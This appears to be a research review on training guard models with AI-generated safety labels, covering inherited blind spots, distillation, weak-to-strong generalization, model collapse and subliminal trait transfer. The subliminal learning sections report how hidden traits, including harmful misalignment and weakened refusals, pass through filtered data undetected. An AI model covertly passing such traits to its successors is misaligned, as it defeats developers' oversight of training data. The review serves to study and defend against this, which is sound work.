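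A blind spot about a whole subject is one of the worst errors a labeler can have, because a student can easily learn it. Suppose a labeler misjudges sarcasm and the student is a small classifier that only counts words. The student can't recognize sarcasm, so the errors act as noise in its training data, though it won't learn to judge sarcasm correctly either. But if the labeler wrongly passes financial advice, even a very simple student can learn to do the same, because words like "invest" and "loan" make the subject easy to recognize.

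Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data can't show whether a student has improved on its labeler. They constructed two cases with identical texts, identical AI labels and therefore identical students. The true answers differed, so the student's squared error was 1 unit higher than its labeler's in one case and 3 units lower in the other. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels. The theory covers squared error and linear learners, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data, so the work explains the mechanism but doesn't predict how much of its labeler's error a particular guard model will inherit.

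### A guard model as the teacher

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) provides an example with real safety labels. *Distillation* means training a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The researchers wanted a safety classifier that could run on an ordinary processor. They had Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 8B label roughly 97,000 prompts from public datasets as safe or as belonging to one of seven harm categories. They chose Llama Guard because it had the best scores among the guard models they tried. For prompts from WildGuardMix, one of the datasets, Llama Guard's labels replaced GPT-4's.

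The researchers found two blind spots, both in material whose correct label they knew from its origin. One source consisted of synthetic personal data, such as invented financial records, which Llama Guard often failed to label as sensitive information. The researchers added that category to all 1,711 rows from that source. Two other sources, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so every "safe" label there had to be wrong. To replace those labels, they first used a smaller version of Llama Guard, which supplied about 140 labels, and then the category suggested by the original dataset, which supplied 11. They dropped the remaining 90 rows.

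They applied these overrides only when loading the data for training and left Llama Guard's own labels unchanged on disk, so anyone can inspect the original labels and train a student with or without the corrections. But such overrides are possible only when the correct label is known from an example's source, so they would not have corrected a blind spot whose errors were scattered across ordinary conversations.

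The teacher also rarely gave a prompt more than one category, and how much a student inherited this tendency depended on its design. The format allowed several categories per prompt, and real requests often need more than one. A threat to publish someone's nude photos along with their address, for example, involves both sexual content and private data. Yet only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the part of the data cleared for commercial use had two categories, and none did in the rest. A student built on the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which writes out its verdict as text, never gave a double label on the test set. Students with a separate output for each category gave double labels on 4.5 to 8.2 percent of the prompts they flagged, because two outputs can pass the cutoff at once. It is unknown whether those double labels were right, because the test set had none either.

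The researchers tested the models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that Llama Guard had not labeled:

| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen student raised false alarms on 23 prompts, against its teacher's 29, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (2.3 to 5.3 percent for the student, 3.2 to 6.5 percent for the teacher). The paper's conclusion presents the lower false-alarm rate as a win over both versions of Llama Guard, but its intervals support this only for the smaller version, whose rate was 11.5 percent. The student also missed 163 more harmful prompts than its teacher, so it may flag slightly fewer prompts of every kind, whereas DistilBERT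 flags more. Some of the teacher's false alarms may also have been random errors that faded in training, as the formula predicts.

Removing the overrides made no clear difference. The researchers retrained one of their neural students, with about 4 million parameters, on the uncorrected labels. Its average F1 over the seven categories rose by 0.021 on the main test and fell by 0.013 on adversarial prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by 0.9 percentage points. They trained each version only once and treat all these changes as noise.

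This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it seems. The overrides affected at most 2.6 percent of the training rows, and most of them concerned a single category, sensitive information. A 0.07 rise in that category's F1 would have raised the average over seven categories by only 0.01. The published comparison gives a separate score for self-harm but none for sensitive information, where the effect should have been largest. Still, the main results don't suggest a big improvement there. With the overrides, the three best-performing neural students scored between 0.37 and 0.42, and their uncorrected teacher scored 0.39.

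The results for harmful advice, which includes medical, legal and financial advice, bear directly on the cryptocurrency example. On the full test set, Llama Guard caught only about 14 percent of it, and its students did about as badly. Most of the missed examples were labeled "safe". Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that because models ranging from 4 million to 8 billion parameters share this failure, it probably comes from the category's definition, which overlaps with both ordinary advice and instructions for crime.

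They may be right, but the students' failures are not independent evidence. All of the students learned from Llama Guard's labels, so they would share its failure even if the category were perfectly clear. The smaller Llama Guard wasn't trained on these labels, but it belongs to the same model family. Researchers could test the two explanations by having people label a few thousand pieces of advice and training the same students on those labels. If the students then succeeded, the problem would be Llama Guard's labeling, not the category.

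### Why more labels don't help

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had no human-labeled version of their training data to compare with. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, did. They trained the same small text classifier on reference labels and on labels from two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These are the classifier's F1 scores, averaged over classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

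| Texts | Reference labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Product descriptions | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Political manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| Abusive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

AI labels were nearly as good as reference labels for deciding whether a film review was positive, but much worse for telling hate speech from merely offensive language in tweets. On the tweets, the larger labeler produced the worse student. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that labelers and students both did poorly on the rarer classes. This is a concern for safety data, where the rare classes are often the ones that matter.

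Adding more AI-labeled examples soon stopped helping. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

```
student's error ≈ distance from the truth to the labeler
                + distance from the labeler to the student
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. More labels shrink the second part by bringing the student closer to the labeler, but they don't change the first part. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), working in a different mathematical setting, similarly concludes that training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, and that mixing them with data that has its own bias generally doesn't either.

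Training a different model on the same labels may not help. Pramanik and colleagues trained models ranging from small classifiers to large language models on their AI-labeled Bengali comments. Every model scored well where the default label dominated and did badly on the classes that people had identified.

Classifiers don't copy their labeler exactly, and two trained on the same model's labels can give different predictions for many individual items. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times. On the manifestos, 82 percent of predictions were the same in all five runs when the classifier was trained on reference labels, but only 30 percent were the same when it was trained on labels from the 7B model.

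Lu and Smith also tried replacing the most doubtful AI labels with reference labels. Replacing the labels on which the 7B model was least certain raised F1 on the tweets only from 56.5 to 61.4. Labeling each item several times with different examples in the prompt, then replacing the labels that changed, worked much better. It raised F1 to 74.1 on the tweets and 78.0 on the manifestos, close to the scores with reference labels. Many of the harmful labels were therefore unstable. But neither method would catch the errors of a labeler that confidently marks reckless financial advice as safe every time. Such errors may also do the most damage. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confidently wrong labels can completely derail a student model when the new data differs from the data the labeler was trained on.

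### Students that outperform their labelers

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for human supervision, they had small models from the GPT-4 family label data and trained larger ones on the labels. They took the gap between the labeler's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model, or student, would reach with correct labels, and measured how much of it the student closed. For example, if the labeler gets 60 percent right and the student gets 70 percent, but would get 80 percent with correct labels, the student has closed half the gap.

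Students beat their labelers in almost every test. On 22 standard language tasks, including some on ethics and common sense, even students with very weak labelers recovered more than 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered over half. Students did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. That task is the closest to the preference labeling used in harmlessness training.

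Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge the student already had from *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, which can help it work out what the labeler meant despite the errors. Rewarding students for trusting their own confident answers, even against the labels, raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the student was much larger than the labeler. Larger students also copied fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones did.

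But the students did copy some errors. They agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the labeler's errors. Burns and colleagues expected the main danger to be systematic errors that are easy to learn. Their early experiments were consistent with this, since students outperformed their labelers by more when the errors were harder to imitate.

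Later methods have done far better on preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model supplied the labels used to train a larger one. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four older methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days.

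One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent, deals with consistent errors directly. It estimates how reliable the labeler is on each item from the labeler's confidence and the student's answers before training. Where the labeler seems unreliable, the method gives more weight to the student's own answers. In the example dataset, such a method might discount the labels on financial advice because they conflict with the student's earlier answers.

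However, it would need a student with good judgment about financial advice. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They think this was because the model's own preferences, measured before training, were too weak to correct the labels. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's answers before training were weaker. The agents could also have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked. A developer with only AI labels can't do that, so the 97 percent is what a student can recover once someone has found the right method, which is harder without correct labels.

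A student's gains over its labelers can also disappear on new kinds of data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a strong student was often worse than its weak labelers on such data. They got better results by having the student learn during training how much weight to give each of several labelers, but this requires at least one labeler that is reliable on the new data.

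### Filtering noisy labels with distillation

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team used distillation to clean its training data. The team split the data in half, trained models on each half with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and used each half's models to improve the other half's labels. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter guard model's F1 scores changed in strict and loose modes.

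| Average change in F1 | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Responses | +0.50 | +0.76 |

The team says that distillation filtered out noisy labels, which is plausible. A random error in one half can't have influenced a model trained on the other half, so that model's prediction will often differ from the wrong label. But the gains are small and uneven. In strict mode, the average gain on prompts came entirely from a 3.3-point rise in F1 on ToxicChat, since the changes on the other six test sets add up to zero.

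In the example dataset, this kind of cleaning would make the blind spot worse. Each half would contain about 100 harmful pieces of financial advice, 90 of them labeled safe. A model trained on either half would learn to label such advice safe, so it would confirm the 90 wrong labels in the other half and change the 10 right ones to safe. If it also removed all the scattered errors, the number of wrong labels in the dataset would fall from 310 to 200, but no label would mark financial advice as harmful. A developer who cleans labels this way should keep the old ones and check which subjects the changes affect.

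### When a student can correct its labeler

A student that can recognize harmful advice after pretraining could plausibly learn either of two rules from the example dataset. "Unsafe if harmful" contradicts all 310 wrong labels. "Unsafe if harmful, except for financial advice" contradicts only 150 labels: the 40 misses outside finance, the 90 false alarms, and the 20 pieces of harmful financial advice that the labeler correctly flagged. The second rule fits the labels better, but the first is closer to what the student learned in pretraining.

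Short training, or a method that rewards the student's own confidence, favors the plain rule. Long training on many labels favors the exception that fits the labeler's errors, because each additional mislabeled item is evidence against the plain rule. This is consistent with the OpenAI experiments, in which some students improved at first and then got worse. It also means that a large dataset can be more dangerous than a small one with the same blind spot.

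A small classifier trained from scratch has no prior idea of harm, so it can average out random errors but has no reason to prefer the plain rule to one that includes the labeler's exception. A large pretrained student is more likely to learn the plain rule, unless it shares the labeler's blind spot, which is more likely if the two are similar models. Finding out which rule the student learned still requires some correct labels on the affected subject. In the example dataset, 50 pieces of harmful financial advice would be plenty, because a student that learned the exception would pass nearly all of them and one that learned the plain rule would flag nearly all of them.

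### Leanings that come from the base model

A student can inherit values from the model it was built on as well as from its labels. Developers usually build a guard model or preference model by training an existing language model, the *base model*, and some of the base model's leanings can survive that training.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten preference models (also called reward models) built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".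 An earlier study had found that two preference models from the same developer, trained on the same data, gave their top scores to "Freedom" (Llama) and "Love" (Gemma).

To confirm the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models on a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset removed most of the gap, but that wasn't enough for models built on Qwen, which favored relationships even more than Gemma did. Two preference models from other researchers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

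These figures show that a developer could check every label in a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still train a model with an unintended leaning. They don't show how many labels a guard model would need to pick up such a leaning, because one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are very different from safety verdicts.

A model's leanings can also come from the labels it is trained on. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites one study in which AI labelers of media bias had distinct political leanings, and another in which two older language models labeled too little text as abusive. Because these leanings appear in the labels, a developer can find them by comparing the AI's labels with human ones.

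A developer can tell the two sources apart by changing one at a time. The difference comes from the base models if two students with different base models but the same labels disagree consistently, and from the labels if two students with the same base model but different labelers disagree. A few thousand items and small models may be enough for a first look, though the base models' leanings will seem larger than after full training because they fade as labels are added.

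Qwen models supplied many of Qwen3Guard's labels, and Qwen3Guard is itself built on Qwen3. A bias common to the Qwen family could therefore have entered through both the labels and the base model, and replacing only one of them might not remove it.

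## What model collapse and hidden trait transfer imply for labels

A blind spot can pass from a labeler to its student in a single round of training. People who worry about AI-labeled data also often cite *model collapse*, a gradual loss of quality as models train on the output of earlier models over successive rounds, and *subliminal learning*, the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to it. Most of the evidence for both comes from text that models wrote, so it may not apply to datasets in which a model only added the labels.

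### Model collapse

In the simplest case of model collapse, you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, calculate their mean and variance, and discard them. You then draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat. Each estimate is right on average, but the next round uses it as the true value, so the errors build up. The mean drifts, and the variance rises in some rounds and falls in others. Because these changes multiply, a 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise leaves only 99 percent of the variance. In a typical run, about 36 percent of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

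Rare things can disappear much sooner. If one text in a thousand is about a certain subject, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of containing none on that subject. If it contains none, a model trained only on that sample has no way to bring the subject back.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation of each passage, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one model generated text about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the real data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

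This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because few developers would throw away all their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, either replacing the dataset with each model's stories or adding those stories to it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories.) The error on test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added.

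Their mathematical analysis is closer to labeling than their experiments are. The inputs stay the same throughout, and in each round a simple linear model gives every input a new numerical label, with some random noise. If *c* is the error of a model trained only on the original labels, the *n*th model in the chain has this error:

```
old labels replaced:  c × n
old labels kept:      c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), always below 1.65c
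```

The fifth model's error is therefore 5*c* if each round's labels replace the old ones, but only 1.46*c* if all the labels stay in the dataset. When the labels accumulate, those from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the data when they are added, so each round's noise adds less error than the previous round's.

This result is reassuring about random errors, but it doesn't cover consistent ones. If every round's labels also had a slight bias in the same direction, the biases would add up by the same formula, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that has no limit. The total would grow slowly, reaching 2.3 times the first round's bias after five rounds and 5.2 times after a hundred.

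### The dispute over what "collapse" means

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then leveled off, and the researchers called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from similar results in the same paper that the model hadn't collapsed, because its error had stopped growing. Two later papers, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), also report that the field has no agreed definition.

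Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all real data. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on keeping old data, so the two papers aren't independent.) But *Context Collapse* (2026), a literature survey, cites a proof that even 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues do take seriously the loss of rare cases, the definition of model collapse that matters most for safety data. Overall measures such as perplexity may not reveal this loss. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models were trained repeatedly on synthetic text based on short biographies, and differences in how they treated demographic groups grew even while their perplexity improved.

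### Repeated labeling

When a model only labels data, the texts don't change, so rare kinds of content stay in the dataset, but the "unsafe" label on that content can disappear.

Suppose that a guard model labels some data, a second guard model learns from those labels and labels new data for a third, and so on. Each model flags 95 percent of the harmful items that its teacher would have flagged, and none that its teacher would have missed. Measured against what the first labeler flags, recall after *n* rounds is 0.95 to the power *n*:

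| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |

The labeler in the example dataset catches 78 percent of harmful items, so its fifth successor would catch about 60 percent.

This calculation assumes that each round loses a new 5 percent. If every student misses the same difficult items, those items are all lost in the first round, and recall stays at 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that a student never catches anything its teacher missed, although students often outperform their labelers. If each student also caught 20 percent of what its teacher missed, recall would be 85 percent after five rounds and would never fall below 80 percent.

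Fresh human labels help in much the same way. In the next table, people label part of the training data in every round and catch every harmful item in it. Each student still catches 95 percent of the share of harmful items that its training labels flag.

| Human share of each round's labels | Recall after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 67% | 66% |
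| 20% | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Even a small share of human labels stops recall from falling to zero, but it takes a large share to keep recall high.

Another safeguard is to have a second model check the labels before anyone trains on them. If the checker finds half of the harmful items the labeler missed, the result is the same as if people had labeled half the data, so the last row of the table applies. This works only if the checker doesn't share the labeler's blind spots.

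A blind spot can also become complete in one round and then stay the same, rather than grow gradually. The idealized student that gives each kind of item its most common label passes all 200 harmful pieces of financial advice in the example dataset, and so does every student after it. These students catch every other harmful item, so recall is 80 percent from the first round on.

Human labels spread evenly over the data wouldn't fix this. If people relabeled a random tenth of the items, they would correct about 18 of the 180 wrong labels on that advice, and "safe" would still be by far the most common label. The student would change its answer only if they corrected at least 81.

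### An experiment with repeated labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when models label part of their successors' training data. Their dataset starts with human labels only. In each round, people label *m* new items, the current model labels *k* more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The researchers tracked a statistic such as the share of images labeled "female". They proved that its total drift can't exceed this limit, however many rounds there are:

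```
(m + k) / m × δ
```

δ is the largest possible difference between a model's predictions and its own training labels on that statistic. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger. The limit is 5δ if people label a fifth of the new items, and there is no limit if they label none.

The size of δ depends partly on what a model does when it is unsure. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two thirds of the time preserves these proportions, but one that always gives the most likely answer labels every woman a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. Most AI labelers give the most likely answer because developers want consistent labels.

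In one experiment, which used simple pictures, half of them of dogs, the share that the model labeled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though models supplied 80 percent of the new labels. The other used photos of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where about 70 percent of the people were female, the first model already labeled 90 percent female, and the figure rose to 97 percent after 16 rounds. It still reached 95 percent when people supplied half of the new labels.

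For the dogs, overall accuracy improved despite the drift, because the dataset was growing.

No published experiment appears to repeat safe-or-unsafe labeling over several rounds. The chains that outsiders can trace are also short. Qwen models labeled data for Qwen3Guard, which then helped label *SafeAtlas-VL*, for a total of two rounds. Relabeling old data from scratch with a new model, as *DT-Guard* did, starts a new chain. The fall to 77 percent is therefore a warning about what could happen, and nobody has measured it in practice.

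### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning needs only one round. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described it in July 2025, and the full study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This was the teacher.
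2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, 30,000 times in all.
3. A filter removed every answer that wasn't a plain list in the right format. The researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these lists.
5. They asked the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Numbers from a teacher with no favorite animal had no such effect.

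More worrying traits can spread in the same way. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers had this damaged model write number lists and removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of innocent questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For students of undamaged teachers, the rate was below 1 percent. In a more realistic test, the damaged model wrote solutions to school math problems. The researchers strictly filtered these for correct answers and harmless content, but a student trained on them still gave harmful answers 8 percent of the time.

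Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start out as identical copies. The teacher takes one small training step, which changes its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) by an amount Δ. The student then takes a small step toward matching the teacher's output on some input, which can be anything at all. If the student minimizes squared error, the core of the argument fits in three lines:

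```
change in the teacher's output:   J Δ
student's step:                   a positive multiple of Jᵀ(J Δ)
overlap of the two steps:         Δ · Jᵀ(J Δ) = |J Δ|², never negative
```

*J* measures how strongly each parameter affects the output for that input. Since the overlap can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the overlap is exactly zero, which is rare. The student therefore picks up a little of whatever the teacher learned, whether that concerned owls or insecure code. With different starting parameters, the student would have a different *J*, and the overlap could be negative. The theorem covers only small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect.

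The experiments mostly agreed with the theorem. GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to copies of itself but not reliably to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company. Even among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and those two reportedly started from the same parameters.

### How strong the transfer is

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's fault passes to its student. They weakened two chatbots' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained copies of each original chatbot on the weakened version's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen2.5 complied with 92 percent of harmful requests and its student with 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for a student of the normal chatbot.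 By their measure, the student inherited 61 percent of its teacher's loss of safety.

For Llama-2, the highest figure was 32 percent, and there seemed to be a threshold. When the teacher complied with 45 percent of harmful requests, its student complied with only 5 percent. These students learned from ordinary prose, which can convey a compliant attitude more openly than numbers can. König and colleagues also didn't check whether randomly weakening the teachers would have had a similar effect. They measured only one round, so it is unclear whether the transfer builds up over several.

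More data makes the transfer stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to be evil and had it write off-topic examples. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7 percent of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent after 40,000, compared with 2 percent for a control student. When trained on few examples, a student whose teacher loved tigers might prefer lions instead. The teacher's favorite animal stood out from the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. A check on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

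The original claim that teacher and student need the same starting model turned out to be too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small open models and counted how often a biased teacher's student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
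|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover Pythia models, and the last covers pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Even the 14 percent is more than three times what chance would plausibly produce, so traits can pass between quite different models, though the effect is much weaker and less dependable. Dong and colleagues also found that transfer between model families was possible but noisier.

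Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived. For a preference for elephants in OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent did. So in some models, a large part of the hidden signal is how often the teacher uses each number.

### Can labels carry a hidden trait?

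An AI labeler can return probabilities, scores, choices between two responses, or bare verdicts. Labels with less detail can carry less hidden signal.

Of all label formats, probabilities can carry the most information about the labeler. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher model memorized a list of inputs and their labels, and students were trained on its probabilities for part of the list. The students learned something about the rest of the list, which they had never seen. Cloud and colleagues added extra outputs, unrelated to digits, to a small classifier for handwritten digits. They then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still learned to recognize digits, as long as its starting parameters matched the teacher's. Graded labels, such as the 0.6 to 0.4 of *Constitutional AI*, therefore preserve more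 information about the labeler than a bare verdict would.

Scores can transfer traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write made-up words or numbers, which a judge with a favorite animal then scored. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by several percent, and often had no visible effect on the student's answers. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences did appear in the students' answers.

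Kim and Choi's judge, however, scored each text by the probability that it would have written the same text itself, rather than giving a verdict. That probability is a much finer measurement than a safety rating.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested labels that record a choice between responses, the kind developers use in harmlessness training. A neutral student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model with a favorite animal. The researchers calculated how much more likely each list was with the judge's preference switched on than with it off. They labeled the list with the highest score "chosen" and the one with the lowest "rejected". To check the effect, they trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed.

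With direct preference optimization, a common way to train on such pairs, the two students' preference for the judge's animal differed by about 13 points for cats and lions, but by only 1.4 for pandas. The judge contributed more than the single bit per label that the paper describes, because it also determined which two of the five lists went into the dataset. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, which amounts to a little over four bits.

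The setup was also unusually favorable to transfer, since subtracting the neutral scores left only the judge's bias. In practice, a judge reads two responses and picks the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried this, the effect mostly disappeared. With the same judge, students trained on the normal labels usually showed a weaker preference for the animal than those trained on the reversed labels. A more strongly biased judge produced the expected effect for lions, a weaker one for pandas, and the opposite for cats.

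According to the paper's abstract, the effect grows over repeated rounds. It did grow when the researchers trained students only on the chosen lists, though the effects were small. With direct preference optimization, the effect shrank in the second round for all three animals, falling from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats.

No one seems to have published a test with bare safe-or-unsafe labels, but there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect. According to Magistrali and colleagues, a number list can contain hundreds of bits of information, so 10,000 lists contain more than a million. The 10,000 labels in the example dataset contain at most about 4,300, and the content of the items accounts for most of those. The theorem also offers less support here because it assumes that every small change in the teacher's output reaches the student. A small change in a labeler alters only the verdicts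 that were already close to the cutoff, and if none of them change, the labels can't transmit anything about the change to the student.

But this doesn't rule out transfer. A preference for owls takes only a few bits to express, and a large dataset has many borderline items. In a guard model, the concern would be a more consequential trait, such as leniency about financial advice that it could pick up from labels on violence and self-harm.

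To test for that, a developer could take one labeling model, make a second version that is lenient about financial advice, and have both label the same dataset with all financial content removed. They would then train two copies of one base model, one on each set of labels, and test both on financial advice. Counting the labels that differ would be an easy first step. If only 10 out of 10,000 differ, any transfer has to come from those 10.

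### Why a record of the teacher helps

Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden signal by reading the most common number lists themselves, asking a language model to find references to the trait, and showing the lists to a model as examples in its prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

Labels raise a similar problem. Suppose a labeler's hidden leaning decides 100 borderline items, and a reviewer would accept either verdict on each. The reviewer would then approve all 100 labels, because the leaning shows only when the choices are viewed together. Even someone who noticed slightly too many "safe" verdicts couldn't tell what else the labels might pass on.

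If a label record names the labeling model, the developer can test that model directly for unwanted traits, which is much easier than looking for traces of them in the labels. The developer can also choose a student whose base model differs from the labeling model's. This should make hidden transfer much weaker, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't always prevent it.

The record has to include the model's full prompt as well as its name, because the teacher that was made to favor owls was an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano with a few extra sentences in its instructions. It would also help to know which models have the same starting parameters, but companies don't always publish this. Cloud and colleagues had to rely on an interview with an OpenAI developer to explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other.

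## Testing a model on labels from the same source

A developer who trains a guard model on AI labels usually tests it on labeled items held back from training. If the same labeler supplied both the training labels and the test labels, a model that repeats the labeler's mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them.

### How the worse model wins

Suppose we test two models on the example dataset. The first copies the labeler exactly, so it scores 100 percent on the labeler's labels, although only 96.9 percent of its verdicts are correct. The second, a classifier trained on other data, catches 90 percent of the harmful items, both in financial advice and elsewhere, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It makes 20 + 80 + 90 = 190 mistakes, so its true accuracy is 98.1 percent.

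The classifier's score on the labeler's labels depends on how often the two give different verdicts. The table assumes that their errors are independent within each group of items.

| Items | Number | Labeler flags | Classifier flags | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice | 200 | 10% | 90% | 164 |
| Other harmful items | 800 | 95% | 90% | 112 |
| Harmless items | 9,000 | 1% | 1% | 178 |
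| Total | 10,000 | | | 454 |

In the first row, the verdicts differ when exactly one of the two flags an item, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. With 454 differences in all, the classifier scores about 95.5 percent. Its true accuracy is 1.2 points higher than the copy's, but it scores 4.5 points lower on the test.

The total also follows from a formula that holds for any two sets of safe-or-unsafe labels:

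```
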